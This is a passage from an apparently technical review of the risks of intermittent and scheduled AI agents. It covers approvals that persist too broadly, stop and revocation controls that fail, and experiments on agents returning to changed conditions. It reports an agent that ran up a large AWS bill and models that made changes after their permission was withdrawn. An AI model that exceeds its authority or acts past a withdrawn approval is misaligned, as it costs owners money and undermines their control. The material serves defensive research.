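At the default interval the assistant wakes 48 times a day, and few people would want 48 messages reporting that nothing has happened. Without those messages, though, the owner can't tell whether the assistant is still working. Two days of silence could mean 96 uneventful runs or a Gateway that crashed on the first evening. A crashed Gateway can't report the problem, and the scheduler inside it stops too. According to OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.8.1, the scheduler catches up after a restart,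 but something has to restart the Gateway first. A small program on another machine could check the run history once a day and alert the owner if the latest entry is more than an hour old.

The run history can list a run as successful even if the work wasn't done. Claude Code marks a cloud task's run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the full transcript. A trading session that couldn't reach the exchange could therefore be marked as a success, and an owner with several nightly jobs is unlikely to read every transcript.

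### Approvals that outlast their task

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command, and many let the user approve similar future commands too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied how eight agents store such approvals. They traced each approval through the agent's source code, from the user's decision to the later check that relies on it. They confirmed the result by changing one detail of a command at a time and recording whether the agent asked again.

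Four of the eight agents studied (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) save an approval as a rule that allows later actions. Cline and Continue rely on general permission settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and Aider's stored rules block actions rather than allow them. The study did not include Claude Code.

Some of the four rules are much broader than others. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a command that changes who may read one file, the agent saves only the program name, `chmod`, and can then change the permissions of any other file without asking. Goose saves only the tool's name, so approving one use of its command-line tool covers every later command.

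Zhang and colleagues measured the effect using tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises. They collected the approvals from a series of ordinary tasks, then looked at other tasks for actions that a newly installed agent would have asked about. The last column shows how many of those actions went through without a request for approval after 64 tasks.

| Agent | What one stored approval covers | Later actions that no longer needed approval |
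|---|---|---:|
| Goose | Every use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Every command that uses the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Commands with the same opening words, in any project | 12% |
| OpenCode | The same exact command, in the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, and Gemini CLI rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Someone who approves a few commands on the first morning may therefore have approved nearly everything by the end of that morning, without ever being asked for such broad permission.

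The similar results for Codex and OpenCode are less expected, since one matches the beginning of a command and the other matches the whole command. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the overlap between old and new work matters, as well as the breadth of the rule. These exercises were varied, whereas a nightly job repeats itself far more. Even a narrow rule could cover most of what such a job does, so the percentages in the table may be too low for intermittent agents. That coverage would be convenient while the job stays the same, but it causes trouble when the job's surroundings change, because a command that runs a script will run whatever the script contains that night.

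Even a narrow Codex rule stores the opening words of the command but not the project, the task or why the user agreed. Ding and colleagues propose that every item an agent keeps should have a defined scope, including the user, task, tool and time it applies to, and a record of where it came from. A Codex rule has little of this, so an owner who reads the rules a year later can't tell which ones still serve a purpose.

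Zhang and colleagues also found that retained approvals made attacks on several of the agents they tested more likely to succeed. Limiting each approval to its original task removed the increase, but the agent then had to ask again whenever a later task needed the same action.

Asking for permission again is reasonable when the user is at the keyboard, but a scheduled run that asks at 3 a.m. stops. Anthropic therefore advises users of local tasks to run a new task once while watching it and to choose "always allow" at each prompt, which prevents stalling by creating lasting approvals. These approvals apply only to that task and are listed on the task's page, where the owner can revoke them, so they are easier to review than a rule that applies to every project. But the task's instructions are in an ordinary text file, and any change takes effect at the next run. Approvals given for the old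 instructions may then cover actions under the new ones, so rewriting a task should include clearing its approvals.

A few tools have no "always allow" option because their developers require the user's approval for every call, so an unattended run that calls one stalls. Stalling may be right for an action such as sending a payment, but a standing delegation would avoid the wait for routine work.

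### Rented machines and late bills

In May 2026 an AI agent tried to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure, to make an index of it. In its first message, quoted in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent said it had until the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire.

The agent decided that the job needed five large servers, each with 48 processors, along with other equipment. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, each time creating another copy of the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have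 done the work.

The key's one-week expiry was of little use because the agent ran up the bill in a single day, and expiry would not have stopped a server that was already running. InfoQ gives only a total for the bill, so we can't tell whether any of it came from servers that kept running after the operator shut down the agent. The case is therefore clear evidence of an agent creating costly commitments too quickly, but only weak evidence of costs continuing while an agent is not running.

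A budget alert would probably have come too late. AWS's budget tools use billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. If the agent spent the money evenly over a day, it spent about $272 an hour and passed $100 after 22 minutes. With a full day's delay, an alert set at $100 would have arrived when the total was over $6,600. For the margin condition, the relevant time is the gap between checks plus the delay in the data. An agent that checked its spending every 12 hours could be acting on figures already a day old.

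InfoQ describes a second case, in which thieves took fixed access keys from a three-person agency's server and used them to run AI models on AWS. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month, but was charged $14,000 in one day. The keys gave full access to AWS's model service, although the agency's chatbot needed only one inexpensive model. With that permission, the thieves could use the models without anyone renting a machine or leaving one running.

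Such cases are weak evidence of how common these losses are. A bill hundreds of times larger than usual gets attention online, but a forgotten $5 server may run up charges for years without anyone writing about it. InfoQ reports a repeating pattern in forum posts but has no figure for how many agents rent machines and return them properly. Published incidents therefore probably overstate the typical loss and miss most of the small ones. A cloud provider could measure how often agents leave machines running by counting those still on a day after the last request from the agent that started them.

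AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, whose analysis InfoQ quotes, recommends blocking large machines in any account an agent uses. He also suggests sending an alert whenever an agent starts one, because AWS records the request within minutes but shows the cost much later. InfoQ adds that each agent should have a separate account, so that the block doesn't affect other work, and argues that these controls would have stopped both incidents at the first request.

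That is plausible for the DN42 agent's first five servers. But an agent that keeps applying the same template can start hundreds of small machines, so the account needs a limit on their number as well as their size. An alert within minutes helps only if someone is there to act on it. For an agent that runs at night, the alert should go to a program that can block new machines and shut down any that the owner hasn't marked as essential.

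## Experiments: whether stopping an agent stops its effects

The standing commitments in earlier sections mostly outlasted their sessions by design or neglect. An agent can also leave unfinished work behind when its owner believes everything has stopped. An action that began during a session can still take effect after the session ends normally, is cancelled, or runs out of time. Several experiments from 2026 tested when this happens, mostly with small programs that each expose one kind of failure.

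### Six frameworks and their stop controls

Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that carries out the model's proposed actions and offers ways to stop them. An *approval gate* pauses a run until a person accepts or rejects an action, cancellation ends a run early, and a timeout ends it at a deadline. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. A framework met the standard if nothing happened during an approval pause, rejected actions never happened, each action happened at most once, and nothing happened after the framework reported a stop. The frameworks don't formally guarantee this behavior, but the controls' names and parts of the documentation suggest it.

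Each test ran a short, fixed program instead of a model, so the results concern the frameworks and not any model's behaviour. Each of the program's "actions" added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log showed whether the action came before or after the stop.

The most serious failure involves two actions in the same step. With the trading agent, it could happen like this:

1. The agent proposes to transfer $5,000 into the account, which needs approval, and to buy 100 units with the money.
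2. The framework pauses the transfer and asks the owner.
3. While the owner decides, the framework carries out the purchase.
4. The owner rejects the transfer, but the account already holds the units.

The pause stops only the branch of the program that contains the approval request. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran, and none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did. The owner could not prevent the same-step actions by deciding faster, because they finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject them.

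A second failure occurs when a resumed run repeats work it has already done. Suppose a step buys 100 units and then asks whether to continue. The owner agrees, the framework starts the step again from the beginning, and the agent buys another 100. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Other frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it.

Cancellation can fail if a tool runs on a separate thread, a part of the program that works alongside the main part. The tool starts preparing an order, the owner cancels the run, and the framework reports that the run has stopped. The thread then finishes preparing the order and sends it. Timeouts can fail in the same way. The deadline passes at 00:10 and the framework reports a timeout, but the order reaches the exchange at 00:11.

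| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Completed work repeats on resumption | Work lands after cancellation | Work lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
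| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, from a separate thread | No, but only because it reports the timeout late |

CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate that could fail. When a deadline passes, CrewAI waits for the late work to finish before reporting the timeout. OpenAI's framework is stricter and rejects timeouts on tools that it can't interrupt.

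Three of the Python frameworks cancelled the same work cleanly when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it. An owner who presses "cancel" can't see whether the running tool can be interrupted.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform that records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat completed work, but a parallel action still ran while approval was pending. Cancellation reached a task only if the task sent regular heartbeats, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply to a heartbeat. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative.

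### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can occur only when a model asks for several actions at once. Khan gave four models three tasks that had prompted such requests in earlier tests, and ran each task 100 times per model. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

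When a model requested the consequential action together with a lookup, the test program ran the action alongside an approval pause, and the action always went ahead. The figure therefore measures how often these models made combined requests on tasks chosen to encourage such requests. The models are no longer the strongest available.

Results were milder on ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 turns with an action that would need approval, and none of those turns included a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 turns with an action needing approval.

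The type of task seems to matter more than any general caution in the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent steps, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both together in all 500 runs. An agent might likewise request a purchase together with the stop order that protects it. If the owner's rules required approval only for the stop order, the agent could hold unprotected units while the owner decided.

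Khan also found 13 public reports of these failures from other developers. Six are about repeated work, two are about work that continued after cancellation, and five are about several approvals pending at once. None of those five mentions an action running while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that harm comes from the experiments. Such cases may go unreported because an owner who rejects one action might never learn that another ran.

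### Processes that survive a stop

Stopping can also fail in the operating system, whatever framework the developer chose. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one. Stopping the wrapper produces a report of success while the real program keeps running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, so developers can avoid the fault.

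*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem on a computing cluster where 16 agents ran scientific simulations. Stop signals reached each agent but not the simulation it had started, because the simulation's process manager ran in a separate operating-system session. The supervisor now signals every process that descends from the agent. The opposite also happened when two agents kept running for 941 and 1,461 seconds after their final reply because a forgotten command was waiting for input. A check that tested only whether an agent was running would have counted both as still working.

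Some products keep tasks running on purpose. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant whose background tasks continue after the conversation ends, so that a user can hang up during a long job. Cancelling a task doesn't undo changes it has already made in other services. An owner therefore needs to know which tasks keep running after a session ends.

### A gate outside the agent

A check at the point where actions take effect doesn't depend on stopping every process. Khan built such a check, called SoundGate, as a separate program that must clear each action before the tool acts. SoundGate holds an action until a person decides, and it blocks retries of rejected actions, repeated actions, and anything from a cancelled run. When Khan routed the actions from the same 1,200 runs through it, none took effect during a pause. In 20 customer-service episodes, it let all 20 legitimate changes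 through and typically added about one millisecond to each.

SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, a condition that security engineers call *complete mediation*. One tool that contacts the exchange directly defeats the gate. The owner can have the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. This doesn't stop actions that take another route, such as writing a file that a second program reads and acts on, so the owner has to restrict those routes separately.

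The gate treats an action as a repeat if its run identity and action key, such as "refund for order 1234", both match an earlier action. The key must stay the same when the agent tries again. The same key in a different run counts as a new action, so an intermittent agent may repeat an action across sessions. If session 41 buys 100 units and crashes, and session 42 counts as a new run, the gate will allow the purchase again. Giving both sessions the same run identity would prevent this, but cancelling session 41 would then block session 42 as well. It is simpler to have session 42 check the account before it buys.

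SoundGate can't recall an order it has already released. It also fails closed, so the agent's baseline right to sell needs another route with its own limits.

### When a withdrawn permission still works

An owner can also try to stop an agent by withdrawing its permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on a system with eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its requests to a tool. Each gateway kept its own copy of the permission. Two receivers accepted withdrawal notices and each passed them on to four gateways.

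The experimenters blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers still acknowledged and stored the withdrawal notice, so the withdrawal looked successful to the sender. Yet 112 of 225 test requests took effect afterwards. The count was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second installation because the design made the four cut-off gateways responsible for exactly 112 requests. The result therefore can't show how often such a fault occurs, but it does show that a notice can be stored without being enforced.

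Liu and colleagues divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set period.

They count a withdrawal as complete only with evidence that every listed gateway enforced it and that no effects occurred during that period. In a further test, a live agent could choose its own next steps after the withdrawal. With one receiver cut off from its gateway, the agent made 344 further requests, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. When the notice got through, the gateways refused all 31 later requests and nothing changed.

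### Quiescence

Work already in progress may continue even after the withdrawal of a permission is fully enforced. In *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), Santos-Grueiro distinguishes stopping future use of a permission from stopping effects already under way. Zhu and Wang combine the two across several services. They call the result *quiescence*, meaning that a withdrawn permission can cause nothing new and that there is a record of every action each service accepted under it before it stopped accepting them.

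Their main example involves a queued message, a reservation and a worker program shared by two owners. Suppose the owners are Alice and Bob, and the reservation is for a rented machine:

1. Alice's agent reserves the machine and puts a message in a queue, telling the worker to confirm the reservation.
2. Alice cancels the task, and the service accepts her request.
3. She revokes the agent's token.
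4. The agent's process exits.
5. The worker reads the message and confirms the reservation, and Alice starts paying for the machine.

All the reports Alice received were true. The service had accepted her cancellation request, the token no longer worked, and the process had ended. But the queue had accepted the message before any of this, and the worker didn't need the agent's token to act on it. A heartbeat-bound credential would not have stopped the message either, unless the worker or the reservation service checked the credential again. Shutting down the worker would have prevented the charge, but it would also have stopped Bob's work.

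Zhu and Wang's remedy starts with a *cut*, a permanent record that the current version of Alice's permission has ended. From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on a permission under that version. The cut alone doesn't stop work that already has permission, such as the message in the queue.

Each service must therefore install a *fence*, a rule that refuses any later request under the old version. The reservation service would then refuse the worker's attempt to confirm Alice's booking. Services can't all install their fences at the same instant, so a service that accepts a request after the cut but before its own fence must issue a receipt that identifies the request and shows that it arrived before the fence. Bob's work continues under his own permission. Alice's job could continue under Bob's permission only after a new decision to authorise exactly that job, so the worker can't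 just change the name on it.

Messages in transit must be tracked separately, because a sender can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and a receiver that nothing has arrived, while a message is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier and fix the list of messages sent under the old permission at the moment of the cut. Every identifier must have exactly one outcome: a known task accepted the message, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

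The verdict is *quiescent* if every service and message is accounted for, *not quiescent* if a check finds work that could still take effect, and *indeterminate* if evidence is missing or contradictory and no such work is known. Waiting alone never changes an indeterminate verdict to quiescent.

Zhu and Wang tested the scheme on 17 prepared cases. In the central comparison, a separate process had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The late action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. It was refused in both cases that used a cut with a fence, and in two further cases where the record-keeping program restarted or a process was working from an outdated copy of the records. Because the action was scheduled first every time, the comparison shows that the fence is what stops it. But all the services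 were local stand-ins, and persuading a real exchange or cloud provider to install fences could be much harder.

### Services that can't be certified

The scheme needs some cooperation from every service involved. Suppose the trading agent emails an order to a small broker that offers no list of pending orders, no way to block them and no expiry time. The broker may have lost the email, or an employee may place the order in the morning. The agent has received no reply in either case, so it has no way to tell which is true.

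Zhu and Wang use this kind of comparison to prove that nobody can reliably certify such a service. A checker that sees the same evidence in both situations must give the same answer in both. If that answer is "quiescent", the checker is wrong when the order is still pending; otherwise, it fails to recognise when nothing remains. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the missing fact is inside the broker's office.

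A service can avoid this limit by providing a complete list of pending work, which would distinguish the two situations, or by enforcing a fence or expiry time, which would make the old order harmless even if nobody could see it.

### An end-of-session inventory

Quiescence alone would not protect the trading agent's account. In Zhu and Wang's terms, an action is committed once it can proceed without another permission check. If the exchange checks permission when it accepts an order but not when it fills one, the buy order could remain open after a verdict of "quiescent", even though the owner could still cancel it. The stop order, however, is meant to stay open. An end-of-session inventory must therefore list accepted orders as well as permissions, and mark which ones should survive.

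| Item when the session ends | Decision | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| Buy order for 500 units | Close | The exchange's final status for the order and the number of units bought |
| Late orders from this session | Close | The exchange or order-checking program now refuses this session's number |
| Session token | Close | Its expiry time, and a refusal when a program tries to read the balance with it |
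| Background price program | Close | Neither it nor any process it started is still running |
| Stop order | Keep | The order is open and covers every unit held |
| Standing delegation and next session's timer | Keep | The delegation's expiry date and the next start time |
| Order that received no reply | Unknown | The order's identifier, the time sent and the most it could cost |

After the model has finished, an ordinary program with its own restricted permission should carry out the inventory. It should first block further orders from the model's session, because a late order could make the finished list wrong. It then cancels the buy order and waits for a final status, because an acknowledgement may mean only that the exchange has received the request. If 200 of the 500 units were bought before the cancellation took effect, the account holds 1,200 units and the stop order covers only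 1,000. The program therefore enlarges the stop order after the buy order has closed, and sends the session's check-in last.

The outcome of some actions will stay unknown. Suppose the agent's last action was an order to buy 500 units at $50, and no reply came from the exchange. The program can look up the order on the exchange by its identifier. If there is no record of it, the order may still be on its way, but a check on session numbers will reject it when it arrives.

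Without such a check, the program should plan as though the purchase went through. The account would then hold 1,500 units and lose $375 an hour if the price fell by $0.25 an hour. Losses would reach the owner's $4,000 limit after 10 hours and 40 minutes, before the next session at noon. The program could request that the scheduler start that session at 10:00 instead.

Scheduling an earlier session won't help with the broker that takes orders by email, because the agent would find no more evidence at 10:00 than at midnight. The owner has to limit the possible loss before the agent uses such a service, for example by keeping only a small balance there.

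## Experiments: agents that return to changed conditions

Even a complete end-of-session inventory starts going out of date as soon as the session ends. Suppose the trading agent leaves both its orders open at midnight and writes in its notes that it plans to sell the 1,000 units at noon because the owner needs the money for a car. By noon, the facts, the agent's permission or the owner's goal may have changed.

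### Facts, permission and goal

During the night the price falls to $48, and the buy order adds 500 units. It then falls to $46, and the stop order sells 1,000. The account now holds 500 units, but the notes still list 1,000. If the agent follows its plan and tries to sell "the 1,000" at $45, its order is for 500 more units than the account holds. An exchange that lends assets to its customers will accept the order, and the account will owe 500 units. If the price returns to $50, buying them back costs $2,500 more than the agent received, and the loss grows if the price rises further. An exchange that doesn't lend will reject the order, which leaves the 500 units in the account without a stop order.

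A change of permission could make the same sale wrong even if the notes had the right number. At 3 a.m. the owner might forbid any sale of more than 200 units. The goal could also change. If the owner decides not to buy the car, the agent no longer has a reason to sell, even if it is still allowed to and knows exactly what it holds.

Each change needs its own check because the information is in a different place. The exchange has a record of the holding, and the service that issues permissions has a record of the sales limit. The decision about the car may appear only in a message from the owner, or nowhere. Checking live data would have caught Knight Capital's use of made-up prices in 2011, but checking a trading account would not show that its owner no longer wants a car.

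### Seventeen approvals that went wrong

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens when an agent acts on an approval that has lapsed or never covered the action. The study starts from 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws the vendor has fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Claude Code, and two Cursor, another coding tool.

In 12 of the cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the user had not approved. One installation dialog hid part of the command the user was accepting. In another case, the user approved a specific version of a plugin, and the product installed the newest version under the same name. In a third, an approval to run a command on one machine also worked on another.

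In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. A user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the product ran the new contents. The case closest to an intermittent agent was in OpenClaw, where the owner tightened the rules while an action was queued and the action still ran.

Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories and excluded four ambiguous advisories. The collection shows that these failures occur in real products, but it doesn't show how often they occur, and most of it concerns one product.

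### One complete justification

Most of the vendors' fixes check a single fact, such as whether a script still matches the approved version. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called *commit-time authorization*. At the commit point, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. For a sale by the trading agent, this means that:

- the owner's approval is still in force;
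- the facts behind the approval, such as the size of the holding, still hold;
- any earlier step it depends on has finished;
- the approval covers this exact order, including the asset and the quantity;
- the session proposing the sale may still act, which a fencing token can establish.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the owner approves a sale of 500 units on Monday, when the account holds 1,000. By Tuesday the account holds only 500. The owner approves a sale based on the new holding, then withdraws that approval but forgets about Monday's. A program that checks each condition separately finds one approval still in force (Monday's) and one that matches the current holding (Tuesday's), so it allows the sale. But the only approval still in force was for selling 500 units out of 1,000, not all 500.

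Every piece of evidence must carry the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the checking program rejects any combination of evidence from different approvals. In a test built to check this rule, a version of the program without it accepted such a combination, and the full version rejected it. All 17 advisories involve simpler failures, so there is no evidence yet that mixed approvals have caused harm in practice.

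The rule also allows an action when two people have each given a complete approval and one withdraws, because the other's approval is enough. A program that checked only the approval the agent first relied on would refuse a legitimate sale if that approval was the one withdrawn.

### Five models and a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro then tested how models behave when their authority changes mid-task. Each agent had 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to a service, and its instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority when nothing else stopped it.

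| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused many of the requests, and the table counts only the runs it answered.

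The first column includes cases no model could have avoided, since the agent had no way to detect some of the changes. But its ordinary reading tools could reveal 14 of the 36 changes, and in those cases GPT-5.6 went ahead without authority eight times and Sonnet nine times, without checking again first.

The strongest three models almost always followed a notice. Qwen often could not, because in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped far less than the notice, except with GPT-5.6, which used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. An intermittent agent gets no signal that a permission was withdrawn during the gap unless some program reports it, so the software that starts the session should give the model the current permissions and not rely on it to check them.

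Measuring only whether an agent finishes its task would miss changes it makes after permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Four of the five models made the forbidden change in every run, and the benchmark's own scoring program gave them full marks.

### Twelve releases and a permitted alternative

A second experiment used the coding agent OpenHands. The agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, the version that customers use. In some runs, the release service withdrew permission after the agent had read it. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 such runs. Their code passed the tests, so the releases would have looked like successes.

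With commit-time authorization, the service accepted all 12 releases that still had permission and none of those that didn't. After a silent withdrawal, the agents published to a separate test site, called staging, in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other, all without human intervention. Staging had its own approval, and the release instructions named it as the fallback, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can find a safe fallback themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing changed, so their runs provide little evidence about either the authorization check or the use of the fallback.

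The trading agent's instructions could likewise list a permitted alternative for each important action. If the exchange refuses a sale because the approval has lapsed, the agent could place a stop order and send the owner a question.

A further test used LangChain, a widely used agent framework. It shows the model the current state when the model proposes an action, collects a person's approval later, and then runs the action without checking the state again. Across the five models, this led to 28 unauthorized writes after a change during the wait for approval. A better model would not have helped, because the model had no turn in which to notice the change. An added check blocked all 28 writes in matching runs.

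### What the protection assumes

The guarantee holds only if every protected action passes through the check, the same complete mediation that Khan's gate requires. The check and the action must also be a single indivisible operation, or the owner could withdraw permission between them. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, under these and a few other conditions, no action takes effect without a complete justification. The services that vouch for approvals and facts must be honest and must never reuse an identifier.

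The owner's policy must also list every fact that matters. If it omits the reason for a sale, such as buying a car, the check will allow the sale even when the purchase is no longer planned. Commit-time authorization therefore handles changed permissions and listed facts well, but it handles a changed goal well only if the owner has listed the goal as a condition.

An exchange is unlikely to check with the owner's approval service at the moment of each trade. For separate services like these, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation, and the exchange uses it up when it accepts the order. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the exchange can still accept the order until the reservation expires. A very short reservation reduces that risk but may expire before the exchange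 can use it. In one test with 16 workers sharing a client program, the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost no 100-millisecond reservations worked.

### Why notes are a poor record of permission

An agent might instead keep a careful history of its permissions and work out which still apply. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is harder than it looks. Suppose two companies each let a manager export data, and each manager passes that permission on to an agent. The second company also gives its agent permission directly. Both agents may export data today. If the managers leave and the companies withdraw the managers' permissions, the first agent loses access and the second keeps it. A note that reads "I may export data" is true for both agents today, so it can't be used to work out which one would lose access.

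Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases like this and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. Four open-weight models working from a short extract of past events solved zero to two of the 16 pairs. When the same models also received a current decision from a trusted source, they solved 15 or 16. The extract left out information the answer depended on, so the result is not evidence of poor reasoning. The result does support having the agent ask the issuing service for an answer at the start of each session, which takes one request.

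### Whether models allow for elapsed time

An agent needs to know how long it has been away before it can judge which of its notes are out of date. It can't rely on its own sense of time. Garikaparthi (2026) found in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models misjudged how long their own multi-step tasks took by a factor of five to ten.

Agents also often misjudge when to recheck old information, even when they are given timestamps. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,864 conversations in which a user asks about something the agent looked up earlier, such as a share price or a regulation. They varied the time before the final question and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed and tested 18 models. Guessing would score 50%. The best model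 scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none passed 65% with them.

The models tended to look things up more often in longer conversations, as if the number of messages indicated how much time had passed. That habit would mislead an intermittent agent returning from a long gap after a short session. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and further training on people's preferences produced large gains in small open models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

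A newer experiment distinguishes between reading the time and using it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The record doesn't show whether the appointment took place. A good answer treats the appointment as past, doesn't assume an outcome and offers sensible advice for that evening.

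The four models that displayed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 such conversations, but 42 of the 92 answers that could be scored still treated the appointment as upcoming. In a wider set of 346 answers, 116 advised preparing for the appointment even though the model had noted in its reasoning that the date was past. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21.

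Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the error from 71 of 118 matched cases to 28. When software compared the dates and told the model that the appointment date had passed, the error disappeared in every model, down from 73 of 123 cases. A longer absence didn't make the problem more obvious, and in one arrangement errors rose from 18 of 93 cases after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120.

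The fix made clear that the date had passed, but 54% of the models' answers then contained words suggesting that the appointment had taken place. That count includes some hedged phrases. Su and colleagues used invented conversations in Chinese, and giving advice about a check-up is very different from making a trade. Still, the result gives designers a specific instruction that is easy to follow. The program that starts the session should calculate how much time has passed and state what follows from it, including what is unknown. For the trading agent, it could add a line stating that the car payment was due yesterday and that there is no record of whether the owner made it.

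### Which old notes an agent checks

An agent with a long file of notes may not have the time or money to check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes models choose to check. The agent inherited six short notes about a business and could look up the current record behind two of them. One note recorded that a discount had driven customers away, and it prohibited using the discount again. A later record had withdrawn the prohibition. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount attractive.

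Models checked a note containing a prohibition in only about one run in five, compared with about two in three for the same note without the prohibition. They seem to have treated a firm rule as settled. As a result, 116 of 150 decisions in the main test followed the outdated note. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on that note, decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten further models, nine from developers new to the study, showed the same pattern.

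These agents obeyed an outdated ban, so the harm was a missed opportunity. An agent that relied on an outdated permission could do more harm, but this experiment didn't test that. It also can't show how often such notes go out of date in practice.

Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not measurably help, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Nakayashiki tested the instruction in a single scenario, in which the outdated limit concerned the most tempting option, so it may work less well elsewhere. Allowing more lookups also helped. With four lookups for six notes, the models checked the prohibition in 89% of runs. The trading agent has only a handful of commitments, so an ordinary program can check all of them every time.

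Personal circumstances are harder to check because no exchange or database holds them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios in which new evidence shows that something an agent remembers about a user is no longer true. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. An agent's own plan could have the same effect, since an instruction to "sell the 1,000" assumes there are still 1,000 to sell. The plan would be safer if it stated the aim, such as "sell the whole holding", and the agent read the quantity from the exchange.

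Saved links and tokens also expire. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use them in time and pass them on unchanged. The best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs. Successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%, so an owner can't assume that a model upgrade while the agent is off will make it better at this. Software can avoid both errors by storing the token, renewing it when necessary and inserting it into requests, so that the model never has to copy it.

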